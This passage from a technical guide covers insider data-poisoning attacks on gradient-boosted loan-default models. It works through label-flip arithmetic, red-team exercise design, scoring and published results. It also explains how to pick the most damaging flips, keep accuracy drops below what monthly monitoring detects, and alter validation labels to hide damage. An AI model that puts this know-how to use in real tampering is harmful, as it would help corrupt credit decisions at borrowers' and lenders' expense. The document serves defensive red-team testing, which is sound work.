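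**Minimum child weight** limits how few flipped records can form their own leaf. Eight records at p = 0.9 have a total H of 8 × 0.09 = 0.72, which is below XGBoost's minimum of 1, so they could not form the leaf in the last example. A leaf needs at least 4 flipped records at p = 0.5, 12 at p = 0.9 and 102 at p = 0.99. The setting therefore gives little protection in the first trees and much more once the model is confident.

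**Minimum records per leaf** is the main limit on small leaves in LightGBM, whose minimum for H is close to zero. It should prevent the leaf of 10 borrowers, although LightGBM estimates the count from h, so a leaf may occasionally hold fewer records than the minimum. Twenty flipped records at p = 0.9 could form a leaf. With λ at zero, its value would be −10, and at LightGBM's learning rate the score would fall from 0.90 to 0.77 in one tree.

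**Depth** limits how precisely a tree can single out the altered records. Six successive splits could isolate self-employed borrowers in one region with a certain loan purpose and a narrow range of incomes, but two could not. LightGBM limits the number of leaves but not the depth, so it can use many of its splits on a small subset of the data if the gain there is high.

A lower learning rate slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the small leaf with two flips reappears in tree after tree, its borrowers' average score approaches the false default rate of 40% at any learning rate, because G reaches zero only at that rate. λ also delays this without preventing it. The scores move closer to 40% as trees are added, so stopping early can help.

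Eisenbürger and colleagues trained XGBoost on a table of bean varieties with 10% false labels. At first the model mostly predicted the true variety for the mislabelled beans, but with more rounds it became equally likely to predict the false one. This took about 60 rounds when each variety was always confused with the same other variety, and about 95 when the errors were spread evenly, so the model learned consistent errors faster. An insider who always flips defaults to "repaid" in one group is more consistent still, but the researchers did not test errors that depend on a record's features, and they ran each experiment only once. Early stopping also needs a validation set that the insider hasn't altered.

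**Row sampling** trains each tree on a random subset of the records. If XGBoost uses half the records for each tree, about a quarter of the trees will include both flipped records from the small leaf, and another quarter will include neither. Correct records drop out just as often, so the average share of false labels stays the same. Sampling makes the effect vary more between trees but doesn't remove it.

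XGBoost can also sample in proportion to √(g² + λh²), which favours records with large gradients. At p = 0.9, this makes a flipped record 6.7 times as likely to be selected as a correctly labelled default. With its default settings, LightGBM's equivalent keeps the fifth of the records with the largest gradients and samples a tenth from the rest. Both methods are off unless the modeller turns them on, but a tester should check whether they are in use, because they make sampling unlikely to leave out a flipped record.

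Two further settings, both off by default, directly limit the values of sparse leaves. A cap of 1 on leaf values would have lowered the score of the 12 flipped records from 0.90 to 0.87 instead of to 0.65. LightGBM's path smoothing pulls each leaf towards the value of the node above it, more strongly when the leaf has few records. With smoothing set to 10, a leaf of 10 records gets the average of the two values. If the small leaf's value is −0.286 after two flips and the node above has a value of 0.385, the result is 0.05, so smoothing can restore the right sign, which λ cannot do.

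### Where hand calculation stops

These examples all treat the scores going into a tree as known, which is safe only for the first tree. In the leaf of 100 borrowers, eight flipped labels lowered p from 0.529 to 0.506 for everyone, including the 92 whose labels were unaltered. The second tree may send those 92 to a dozen different leaves, which they share with borrowers who were not in the original leaf. If a split also switches, as from A to B, the calculation must be redone from that node onward and for every later tree.

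Brophy and colleagues compared removing a record and retraining against methods that hold the splits fixed. Removing one or a very few records often made small but significant changes to the trees' structure, and the results of retraining correlated very weakly with those of the other methods. Sharchilev and colleagues' full method, which tracks the changing scores through all the trees, was slower than retraining from scratch.

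Even for the first tree, a careful hand calculation may not match the software exactly. XGBoost warns that its implementations differ somewhat from the mathematical description. Hand calculation is good for choosing which records to alter and predicting the direction of the first change, but a tester has to retrain the model to find out how far the final scores move.

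## Setting up and scoring a red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organisation carries out on its own system to learn what a real attacker could do. For a loan model, it can measure how much the model's decisions change when someone alters a given number of records, or it can test whether staff and automatic checks notice the alterations. A good result on one test is little evidence about the other.

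In a sensitivity test, a script alters the records, retrains the model and compares the scores, hundreds of times if necessary. This requires no secrecy and very few people. A detection test needs people who don't know what the red team has altered, so it produces a few dozen results at most. A good result on one test doesn't rule out a successful attack. A model might withstand 50 false labels that nobody noticed, but the insider could then try 500 the next month. Staff might catch every batch of 1,000 altered records, when 10 would have been enough to get a loan approved for the insider's relative.

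### Permission and an isolated copy

The exercise starts with a signed document, because a tester who alters loan records looks just like a real malicious insider. The document should name the people who will alter data, the accounts and tables they may use, the dates, and someone who can stop the exercise at any time. The owners of the data and the model should sign it, as should the person responsible for borrowers' privacy, since the copied data will contain real people's financial records. It is easy to draw the scope too narrowly. For example, if it covers the training table but not the script that derives the labels, the red team won't test a change to the script that could flip thousands of labels at once.

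The document should also appoint a referee from outside both teams, who keeps the list of altered records and does the scoring.

The red team then works on a copy of the data and the pipeline. Permissions have to guarantee that nothing poisoned reaches production, because people make mistakes. The copy's accounts should not be able to write to live storage or publish a model, and the live system should accept only tables and models that its own pipeline produced. Poisoning can also reach production indirectly if the copy sends its scores to the live case-management system, because analysts may act on them and their decisions will become next month's labels.

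If a fully isolated copy leaves out the label rule or runs a different version of XGBoost, the exercise measures damage to a model that nobody uses. The referee can check the copy by retraining on it while it is untouched and comparing the scores with the live model's. If the scores differ by more than they would between two ordinary retrainings, the copy needs fixing before the exercise starts.

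### Fixing the attack in advance

The red team next picks an insider profile and records whether that insider could test the attack before using it. MITRE's *ATlAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, has an entry for verifying an attack on an offline copy of the model. A modeller could do that in an afternoon, but a collections clerk could not. If the red team retrains the model a hundred times to find the ten most damaging label flips, its results describe an attack by the modeller, even if it chose the clerk's profile.

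The team should also set the poison budgets before the first run, for example 10, 50 and 4,400 false labels for a labeller. Otherwise, it can always report success by adding false labels until the attack works, or report that the model is safe by stopping early. With fixed budgets, it has to report the result at each one.

Poisoning budgets should be stated as numbers of records, because percentages are ambiguous. In Armory's *Poisoning*, the manual for a test bed funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, "fraction poisoned" means a share of one class for some attacks and a share of the whole dataset for others. If 10,000 of a lender's 100,000 loans defaulted, 10% could mean 1,000 of the defaulted loans or 10,000 of all the loans.

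### Control runs and the test set

A control run shows what the model would have done without the poison. One control run is not enough, because retraining on clean data can also change the model slightly. The red team should train several pairs of models, each with one poisoned and one clean model, using the same random seed within a pair and a new seed for each pair. XGBoost's default settings use every record for every tree, so changing the seed alone may not change the model. The team should also use each seed to redraw the split between training and validation records, while keeping the test set the same.

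Suppose five pairs give these accuracies:

| Pair | Control run | Poisoned model | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 90.9% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.6% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 91.1% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 90.6% | 0.4 |

The average loss is 0.3 points. The 95% interval calculated from the five differences runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, so the poison almost certainly did some harm. A tester who treated the two columns as unrelated groups would get an interval from −0.05 to 0.65 and might conclude that the poison had no effect. Neither interval accounts for chance variation in which records the red team altered. If the attack picks records at random, each pair needs a new selection to capture that variation.

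Control runs can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python security library SecML-Torch, trains a small neural network to read handwritten digits, once on "normal" data and once after swapping the labels of half the 0s and 1s. The model trained on swapped labels was more accurate, at 81.6% against 72.4%. This is probably because the code takes its "normal" data from the tutorial's previous demonstration, which adds a trigger and the label 1 to some of the images, so the control run was poisoned too. The control model also misread 9% of the real 0s as 1s. The code poisons 20% of the images in that earlier demonstration, although the tutorial's text says 10%.

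The red team must not have access to the test set used for the final score. The labels in that test set should come from the trusted set, and the red team should tune its attack on other records. Otherwise, if it tries 30 variants and reports the most damaging one, part of the measured damage will be due to chance in those particular test cases.

Some insiders can alter the lender's test records, and the exercise should let them. The referee then scores the model twice, first on the test set the insider has altered and then on the protected one. The gap between the scores measures how much of the damage the insider can hide. In the earlier example of the self-employed borrowers, the scores would be 100% and about 85%.

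### The defenders

In a detection test, a separate team looks for tampering. That team should not include anyone who designed the attack, since they would know where to look. The red team also should not build the screening method, because it could tune the method to detect its own poisoned data.

The defenders also need the logs, alerts and earlier snapshots they would have in their real work, which an isolated copy often lacks. The referee can replay a month of ordinary edits through the copy, with the red team's alterations mixed in, and ask the usual reviewers to sign off as they normally would. Reviewers who know about the exercise will probably look harder than usual, so their detection rate is best treated as an upper limit.

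### Clean-up and the report

When the exercise ends, the referee deletes the poisoned tables and models, closes the accounts and checks the live training table against the list of altered records. Backups are easy to forget, and if a nightly job has saved a poisoned table, someone may restore it a year later without knowing it is poisoned. If the lender wants to repeat the test after fixing a weakness, the referee can keep one poisoned copy offline.

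The report should list every attack the red team tried, including those that failed, and give the budget, the random seeds and what the defenders knew for each. Only a few people should receive the report, because it explains how to corrupt the lender's model.

### Scoring the damage

Loss of clean accuracy is the control run's accuracy minus the poisoned model's, on the protected test set. Armory reports clean accuracy for all classes and for the class that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A lender should report it for the whole test set and for the targeted group, though the damage may not show even in the group's accuracy.

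The test set includes 400 self-employed borrowers, 60 of whom defaulted. Suppose the control model would refuse 80 of the 400, including 40 of the defaulters, and the poisoned model would approve everyone. If an approval counts as right when the borrower repaid and a refusal counts as right when the borrower defaulted, both models are right about 340 borrowers, so their accuracy is the same.

The attack success rate does show the difference. The targeted cases are the 60 defaulters, and the poison changed the outcome for 40 of them, so the rate is 67%. Armory's definition gives 100%, because it counts every targeted case that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended, including the 20 defaulters whom the control model also approves. Readers comparing published success rates need to know which definition each one uses.

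Armory's *Measurement Overview* distinguishes predictions that are simply wrong from those that match the attacker's chosen output. A loan-default model has only two possible outputs, so it can be wrong about a given borrower in only one way. The distinction matters more for a model that sorts malware into several families, because a wrong label may not be the one the attacker chose.

A red team testing a backdoor has to score the same cases with and without the trigger. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an experiment with a neural network that classifies sounds, the attack succeeded equally often with or without the trigger when the target class was rare, so it was effectively label flipping. A red team that scored only the triggered cases would have mistaken it for a working backdoor.

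Most lenders care most about the money lost at the decision threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $6,000. The lender should decline anyone whose probability of default is above one in seven, or about 14%. In the example, the poisoned model approves 80 more borrowers than the control model. The 40 who default cost $240,000 and the 40 who repay bring in $40,000, so the attack costs $200,000.

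This calculation leaves out score changes that don't cross the threshold, so it should use the threshold the lender applies. If the lender resets the threshold after each retraining, the exercise has to do the same.

### Scoring detection

Poison recall is the share of altered records that a screening method finds. If a data engineer alters 1,000 of 100,000 records and the screen flags 1,500, of which 700 are poisoned, recall is 70%. The other 800 are false alarms, which make up 0.8% of the clean records but more than half of the flagged records that someone has to check.

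False alarms may also fall mostly on one group. Armory measures this by splitting each class into two parts and taking the difference between the shares that the filter removes from each. A lender could make the same comparison between its own groups of borrowers. A filter that removed 4% of self-employed borrowers and 0.5% of everyone else would itself distort the model.

Armory also provides a "perfect filter", which uses the attacker's list to remove exactly the poisoned records. If the model still performs worse than the control run after perfect filtering, better screening won't recover the remaining loss, because it comes from the missing records.

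Time to detection runs from the first altered record to when someone reports a suspicion. The calculation has to include attacks that nobody finds. Suppose the defenders find six of ten attacks, after 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 9 days, and have missed the other four when the exercise ends on day 30. The average for the six is 4 days, but the median for all ten is 7.5. Either may be too slow for a lender that retrains its model every night.

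### A blind trial with 40 copies

A fair trial includes clean tables, because defenders who know that every table is poisoned can score 100% by reporting tampering every time. Even honest defenders will keep searching until they find something. The referee prepares 40 copies, has the red team alter 20, and gives the defenders all 40 in random order. The defenders then report whether they think each copy has been tampered with. They should not be told how many are poisoned, because they could use the count to guess the last few.

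Suppose the defenders report 18 of the 20 poisoned copies and flag no others. Their detection rate is 90%, but with only 20 poisoned copies, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%.

Even with no false alarms in 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 20 copies is (1 − f)²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 13.9%. At that rate, a lender that retrains weekly would investigate about seven clean tables a year.

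| Copies of each kind | Poisoned copies found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Upper bound on false alarms if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% to 99.7% | 26% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% | 14% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | 6% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 3% |

An automatic screen can check 200 copies overnight. Staff who need two hours per copy would take 80 hours to check even 40.

These intervals assume that the copies are independent trials. If the red team puts the same 50 false labels in all 20 poisoned copies, it has run only one trial. Pooling copies with different budgets can also hide a lower detection rate for small attacks, which are the ones a careful insider would choose. If ten copies have 1,000 altered records and ten have 50, the defenders might find all ten of the larger attacks and eight of the smaller ones. The interval for the smaller attacks alone is 44% to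 97%.

If all 40 copies come from the same table, a defender can also compare them record by record, and any value that differs must be the red team's work. To prevent this, the referee should hand over one copy at a time and take it back, along with any extracts, before releasing the next. Poisoned and clean copies should also go through the same export script. If the red team's software saves an income of 45000 as 45000.0, the defenders may detect the decimal point instead of the poison. The clean copies should contain a normal month's corrections, because ordinary edits will cause most false alarms in practice.

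Half the tables in this trial are poisoned, which is far more than any lender should expect. If one in 100 of a lender's tables were poisoned, a team with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise between five and six false alarms for every poisoned table it caught.

### A published exercise on XGBoost

Hall's 2019 article discussed insider attacks without testing them. Hall, Curtis and Pandey later turned the idea into an exercise in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, a 2023 O'Reilly book with a public code repository, where they devote a chapter to attacking their own models. Another chapter, *Security for Machine Learning*, justifies the exercise by listing insider manipulation of training data among the main threats and warning that textbook model assessment will not detect it.

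O'Reilly's *Red-Teaming XGBoost* sets up an ordinary XGBoost model and one with constraints and a high penalty λ, both on tabular data. The red team first attacks as outsiders, by copying the model through its queries and by crafting inputs that fool it. They then act as insiders who change the pipeline through data poisoning and backdoors. The exercise tests whether transparency and a high λ are adequate defences.

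Attacking two versions of a model in the same way is a sound design and easy to copy. But the two models differ in both the constraints and the penalty, so if the attack harms the second one less, the comparison can't show which change helped. A lender with the same question should train four models, one for each combination of constraints and penalty, and give each its own control runs without poison, because constraints may lower accuracy on their own.

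Constraints and a high λ will probably give only partial protection. Constraints in XGBoost usually force the score to move in one direction as a feature rises. False labels then can't teach the model that more late payments make default less likely, but they can still distort scores through an unconstrained feature such as region. A high λ shrinks leaf values but, as the earlier calculations showed, can't correct the sign of a leaf value that false labels have reversed. The chapter's design also measures only sensitivity, since it has no separate team trying to notice the attack.

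### What the public tools offer

As of December 2026, none of the best-known public tools and catalogues includes a ready-made poisoning test for gradient-boosted trees, but they are useful for parts of a red-team exercise.

**MITRE ATLAS** is useful for writing the scope document. Its entry on training-data poisoning, revised in July 2026, covers attackers with direct access to a training pipeline and applies to predictive models as well as chatbots. The entry also includes removing records, which NIST's definition of poisoning leaves out. ATLAS is a catalogue with no software to run, so it works equally well for tree models. It is less useful for defences. MITRE's companion catalogue, D3FEND, matches attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they affect, but its page *Poison Training Data* lists no countermeasures yet.

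**Dioptra**, NIST's test bed, is mainly useful for keeping track of experiments. According to NIST's *Motivation*, it lets researchers swap datasets, models and evaluations while keeping the results reproducible. The examples there are image classifiers, but NIST's *Plugins* says each step of an experiment is an ordinary Python function, so a tester can run XGBoost in Dioptra by writing the training and poisoning steps. NIST's *Dioptra Components* describes saved versions of each experiment, which suit control runs well. It also describes a single user group called "public", so red and blue teams should use separate installations. Otherwise, the defenders may be able to look up how the data was poisoned.

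The **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox**, a Python library, supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and tabular data, but most of the attacks in its *art.attacks.poisoning* module need a neural network, and one needs a support vector machine. The exception is the plain backdoor attack, which applies a change the tester defines and switches the label without using a model. Its output can go straight into a tree model's training table. The clean-label backdoor needs a substitute model with gradients, so a tester would have to check whether its poison also works on trees.

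GARD was DARPA's programme on defending AI against deception. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's researchers produced Armory and worked on the toolbox. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. It quotes budget documents that attribute brittle defences partly to "weak methods for testing and evaluation".

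Armory's poisoning tests cover images, video and audio. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an entry in a software index, shows no changes to the original software in the past year and reproduces a notice reserving it for GARD's own researchers. The notice directs everyone else to a successor, Armory-library, which specialises in evasion, with poisoning planned for future releases. A lender can still use Armory's measures, since they require only predictions, true labels and the list of altered records.

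## Measuring how far altered labels lower accuracy

To test against an insider who wants to make the model worse overall, the red team can repeat its comparison with the control runs at several poison budgets. Plotting accuracy against poison budget gives a damage curve.

### Random flips and chosen flips

A tester should draw the curve twice. For the first curve, a script picks records at random, flips their labels and retrains the model, with a new selection for every pair of models. This shows how much careless errors lower accuracy. For the second, the red team chooses the most harmful flips that the insider profile allows.

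Suppose 5,000 random label flips in a lender's table of 100,000 loans lower accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and 400 chosen flips lower it by the same amount. Each chosen flip does as much harm as 12 or 13 random ones. A labeller who decides 20 cases a day would need 250 working days to make 5,000 random flips, but with good information about which labels to flip could do the same damage in 20. A lender that had tested only random flips would badly underestimate the damage that labeller could do.

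The gap between the curves also suggests what to fix. If the gap is small, any false label does harm, and rechecking labels is worth the money. If it is large, most of the damage comes from knowing which records to alter, so it helps to restrict who can see the model's scores and who can pick their own cases.

The random flips should go in the same direction as the chosen ones. An insider who wants risky loans approved would flip only defaults. If 10,000 of the 100,000 loans defaulted, 1,000 flips drawn from the whole table would turn about 900 repaid loans into defaults and only about 100 defaults into repaid loans. Unless the random flips also come only from the defaults, the accuracy gap between random and chosen flips will reflect both which records were flipped and in which direction.

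Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare, so many studies report the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of predicted defaulters who really default, with recall, the share of real defaulters whom the model identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count correctly predicted repayments, so a model that approves everyone can't get a good score. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, assume the attacker flips labels mainly to lower recall, for instance to make a malware detector miss more malware.

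### Timber's results on random forests

The most detailed results for chosen label flips come from Timber, an attack on decision trees by Calzavara and colleagues. Timber first trains a tree on clean data and marks the "stable" records at each node, whose labels could change without changing the node's best split. To test a flip, it follows the record down the tree to the first node where the record is not stable, and retrains only from there. In the paper's example, a flip in a table of 1,000 records doesn't change the top split but may change the one below it, so Timber retrains on only the 400 records that reach the lower node.

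Timber finds the same label flips as the plain greedy search described earlier, usually faster. On Musk2, a dataset of molecules, the plain search had not finished after ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes. On the small Breast-Cancer dataset, the extra bookkeeping made Timber slightly slower.

The attacker flipped labels in only one class, with limits ranging from 1% to 10% of the training set. The table shows the results at 10%, along with those of two attempted repairs: relabelling records to match their nearest neighbours, and bagging, which takes a vote among models trained on small subsets.

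| Dataset | Records | Accuracy, clean to poisoned | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | F1, neighbours | F1, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 0.96 to 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 0.99 to 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.94 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 0.96 to 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Musk2, accuracy fell by only 8 points, but the two scores together imply that the poisoned model found only about a quarter of the positive cases. Since 15% of the molecules are positive, a model that labeled every molecule negative would still be 85% accurate.

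A budget of 10% of all records can also be a large share of the attacked class. It equals about two-thirds of the positive records in Musk2 and about 40% in Wine. In the lender's table, where a tenth of the loans defaulted, it would cover every default and leave the model no examples of default to learn from. Testers should therefore give the budget both as a number of records and as a share of the attacked class.

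Both repairs helped, but neither was reliable. Averaged over Timber and a faster variant, each restored about 0.15 of F1 and left a loss of 0.16 or 0.17. The researchers tuned each repair for the best F1, so a real defender may do worse. Bagging recovered all the lost F1 on Breast-Cancer, but that dataset is so easy that a tree with a single split scores 0.95.

The faster variant accepts the first flip that does any harm instead of looking for the worst one. On Musk2 it lowered F1 to 0.34, further than the full search did. A greedy search can therefore miss worse combinations of flips, so a curve of chosen flips shows the damage from one attack, which may be less than the maximum.

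Calzavara and colleagues tried random flips but left them out because they did so little harm, so the paper doesn't show the gap between random and chosen flips. The better of two attacks that didn't use knowledge of the model lowered F1 on Musk2 to 0.49, and using that knowledge lowered it by a further 0.10 to 0.15.

These numbers are for random forests of 7 to 15 trees and should not be quoted for XGBoost. As explained earlier, Timber's shortcut is also hard to apply to boosted models. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and every setting, which is realistic for a modeller but not for a clerk.

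For a boosted model, a tester can run a smaller greedy search and retrain the model in full for each candidate flip. Trying 200 randomly drawn candidates for each of 50 flips takes 10,000 retrainings, or about 14 hours at five seconds each. The resulting curve will probably understate how far a patient modeller could lower accuracy.

### Boosted trees with random false labels

Most of the direct evidence on boosted trees concerns randomly flipped labels. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) reports the effect of flipping between 10% and 100% of the labels in each class of a malware dataset with 8,054 samples from seven families. XGBoost, LightGBM and an ordinary gradient boosting machine all started at about 98% accuracy or higher. The ordinary machine stayed relatively accurate as more labels were flipped. XGBoost and LightGBM did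 much worse, only slightly better than a random forest, whose accuracy fell almost linearly until 60% of the labels were flipped.

The difference is surprising because all three boosting programs work in the same basic way, but their settings may explain it. The ordinary gradient-boosting machine in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, grows trees of depth 3 by default, compared with 6 in XGBoost, and shallower trees are worse at isolating false labels. The paper doesn't report tree depths or learning rates, so its results don't show whether the program or its settings caused the difference.

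The paper also contradicts itself about which labels were flipped. They are test labels in the introduction but training labels in the description of the experiments. They must have been training labels, because another model, a support vector machine, kept almost all its accuracy with 60% of the labels flipped. That couldn't have happened if the test labels had been false too.

A finding that a seven-class model can stay accurate with 60% false labels does not apply to a lender's two-class model. With seven classes and false labels spread evenly over the six wrong classes, the true label remains the most common one until about 86% of the labels are false. With two classes, "default" and "repaid", that limit is 50%.

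Eisenbürger and colleagues tested XGBoost on Adult, a two-class census table. In a single run, they flipped 30% of the training labels at random and used early stopping. The model was 85.9% accurate on true labels. XGBoost usually reaches about 87% on the clean table, so the flips seem to have lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, though the model identified just 57% of the positive cases.

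In the bean experiments, XGBoost learned consistent errors faster than scattered ones, and the consistent errors also did more harm. With 30% false labels and no early stopping, they lowered test accuracy much faster.

Damage curves for different models can cross, so the model with the best clean accuracy may be the wrong choice for a lender that expects tampering. Luo, Quan and Xu (2023), in *Robust-GBDT*, describe boosting as more accurate than bagging when there are few false labels, but less accurate when there are many. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) plots the average rank of boosting methods on clean data against their rise in error when labels are false. A lender could make the same comparison between the models it is considering.

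None of these experiments includes results for CatBoost. Su and colleagues argue that boosting programs remain vulnerable to label noise, despite improvements in speed and usability, because the size of the gradient still drives their training. That reasoning should apply to CatBoost, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly CatBoost's accuracy would fall as more labels are altered.

### A theorem about noise and boosting

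Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting with a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards, such as logistic loss. They prove that for every such loss and every rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that the method learns perfectly when the labels are clean but gets half wrong when they are noisy.

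Their construction needs only four records, all with the true label 1. With one choice of numbers, the two features are:

- (1, 0) for the first record
- (0.05, 0.25) for the second
- (0.05, −0.05) for the third and fourth, which are identical

The model multiplies the first feature by a weight a and the second by a weight b, adds the results, and predicts 1 if the total is positive. Using the first feature alone gets all four records right.

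With 10% of the labels false, each record appears nine times with label 1 and once with label 0. A large a makes the model very confident about the first record, so the false copy of that record adds a large loss. This limits a, and the model can then reduce its loss by increasing b, which raises the second record's score five times as much as it lowers each of the last two. Under logistic loss, the best weights are about a = 2.92 and b = 3.54. The third and fourth records then score 0.05 × (2.92 − 3.54) = −0.03, and the model gets both wrong.

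Early stopping doesn't help here, because rotating the four points can make the model reach the bad weights in its first round. Long and Servedio also trained LogitBoost, an early method that uses logistic loss, on 100 artificial tables, each with 21 two-valued features and 10% false labels. Its average training error was 30%.

The proof depends on a simple model that can only add up fixed features with weights, which amounts to drawing a straight line between the two classes. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) reply that the failure comes from this restriction, not from the loss or from boosting. An earlier version of their paper, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), proves that a decision tree built by boosting with a convex loss such as the logistic classifies the same records correctly at any noise rate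 below 50%.

The reason is easy to see in a single leaf. If a share p of its borrowers truly defaulted and a share η (eta) of all labels flips at random, the share labelled "default" becomes

η + (1 − 2η)p

This is above one half whenever p is. For example, with η at 20%, a leaf with 80% defaults appears to have 68%, so the model still predicts default.

The reply makes a convincing case that the theorem gives no reason to expect XGBoost to collapse under random noise. It offers much less reassurance about insiders because, like the earlier proof about single trees, it does not cover sparse leaves or deliberately chosen label flips.

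Label flips can hurt a lender whose threshold isn't one half, even when they are spread evenly. If 10% of all labels flip at random, a group with a true default rate of 5% appears to default 14% of the time. A lender that declines anyone with a predicted risk above one in seven would start refusing borrowers whose true risk is just over 5%. Accuracy measured at a threshold of one half would hardly change, so the damage curve should use the lender's own threshold.

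### Early stopping and the validation set

Early stopping often helps on real tabular data. The first trees pick up patterns that many records share, and a few scattered false labels hardly affect those patterns. Later trees have smaller errors left to correct and begin to fit the false labels one by one. Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving, which can be before the model has fitted most of the false labels. Eisenbürger and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but found that it was not enough on its own.

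Random errors in the validation set do limited harm. They raise the validation loss and make it noisier. But learning one borrower's false label in the training set doesn't help the model predict another's in the validation set, so the loss still stops falling at about the right time.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. In the earlier attack on the self-employed borrowers, the insider relabelled all the defaults, 15% of the group, as repaid. As training continues, the model's predicted default rate for the group drops from 10% to 2%. The group's average loss, measured against true labels, rises from 0.43 to 0.60, which is a reason to stop training. But if the insider has changed the validation labels too, the measured loss falls from 0.11 to 0.02, so adding more trees appears to improve the model.

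A clean validation set may not reveal the damage either. The group makes up only 2% of the table, so the rise of 0.17 in its loss adds 0.003 to the overall loss, and small improvements elsewhere can hide that increase. Tracking the group's loss separately would help, but only if the lender knew which group to track.

The experiments above don't measure the effect of a poisoned validation set. A red team can measure this by running the test twice at each budget, once with validation labels from the trusted set and once with labels that the insider could have altered. It should record the accuracy and the number of trees for each run.

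### How large a drop would stand out

To interpret a drop in accuracy, the tester needs to know how much accuracy varies between ordinary retrainings. The five control runs in the previous section ranged from 90.8% to 91.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. Based on those runs, ordinary retraining would produce a single new model that scored about 0.6 points or more below their average on the same test set less than one time in 20, so a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

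Live monitoring is less sensitive because the test records usually change along with the model. With 20,000 test records and 91% accuracy, the choice of records adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points to the measured accuracy. If a lender compares each month's model with the previous month's, accuracy has to fall by about 0.8 points for the drop to stand out, and by more if the borrowers have changed.

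The red team's paired runs can detect much smaller losses, such as the 0.3 points in that example, which the lender would probably never notice in its monthly figures. The attack on the self-employed borrowers would also add at most 0.3 points to the error rate. Timber reports losses of 8 to 25 points, which would be obvious anywhere, but its attacks used much larger budgets relative to the size of the table.

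The tester can mark this limit on the damage curve. At the budget where chosen flips lower accuracy by 0.8 points, monthly monitoring has only an even chance of detecting the attack. It catches about 19 attacks in 20 only when the drop reaches about 1.5 points.

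## Measuring whether chosen cases can be steered

An insider who wants a few bad loans approved has no reason to lower the model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, a drop that might show up in monthly monitoring. To test whether such an insider could succeed, the red team has to choose the cases in advance and compare their scores under the poisoned model and a control model.

### Why overall accuracy can stay the same

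Accuracy is measured only on the test set. An attack that changes the model's output only for a rare combination of feature values will affect few test records, and often none.

The values don't have to be rare individually. Suppose 1 in 50 of a lender's past borrowers wanted the money for a boat, 1 in 40 asked for exactly $9,000, and 1 in 50 had been in the same job for exactly 11 years. If these facts are unrelated, only about one record in a table of 100,000 combines all three. An insider who gives 100 training records this combination and the label "repaid" supplies nearly all the training evidence about it. The poisoned model may then be wrong about the one genuine borrower with the combination, who has a one-in-five chance of being in a test set of 20,000. If it is, test accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points on average.

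*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes altered records as counteracting the influence of the genuine records around them. They do this most easily where they are numerous, where genuine records are sparse, or where the model was already unsure. Larger target groups are harder to steer. The 2,000 self-employed borrowers in the earlier example have many genuine records, so an insider would have to change many more labels, and the attack could lower the model's accuracy by up to 0.3 points.

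### Eight altered records in 30,000

Hall (2020) demonstrated an insider's version of this attack in a course notebook. The data covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. Hall assumed an attacker who knew the data and the modelling process intimately, and altered eight records.

Hall picked the eight at random from defaulters whose records showed a two-month payment delay in September and none in August. He changed the delay to 1.5 months, gave all eight the same amount for one earlier payment, and relabelled them as non-defaulters. The shared amount was an optional "watermark" that would help the attacker track the records or submit similar applications later.

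A model from an earlier lecture, trained on clean data, gave the eight altered records an average default risk of 0.58. The model trained on the poisoned table gave them 0.19. Hall had changed fewer than 0.03% of the records, so a very small change may have had an alarmingly large effect. However, the comparison mixes the effect of the poison with several other differences.

Hall scored only the altered records, but the attacker needs low scores for future applicants. The notebook splits the table into training and validation records after the poisoning, with 70% going to training, so five or six of the eight altered records were probably in the training set. If the model gives a low risk to those records, it may simply have memorised their "repaid" labels.

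There is some evidence of a wider effect. The chance that all eight altered records landed in the training set is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so at least one was probably left out. Yet the highest of the eight poisoned scores, 0.25, was less than half the lowest clean score, 0.55. This evidence isn't fully independent of training, because any altered records left out of the training set went into the validation set, which the notebook also passes to its training function.

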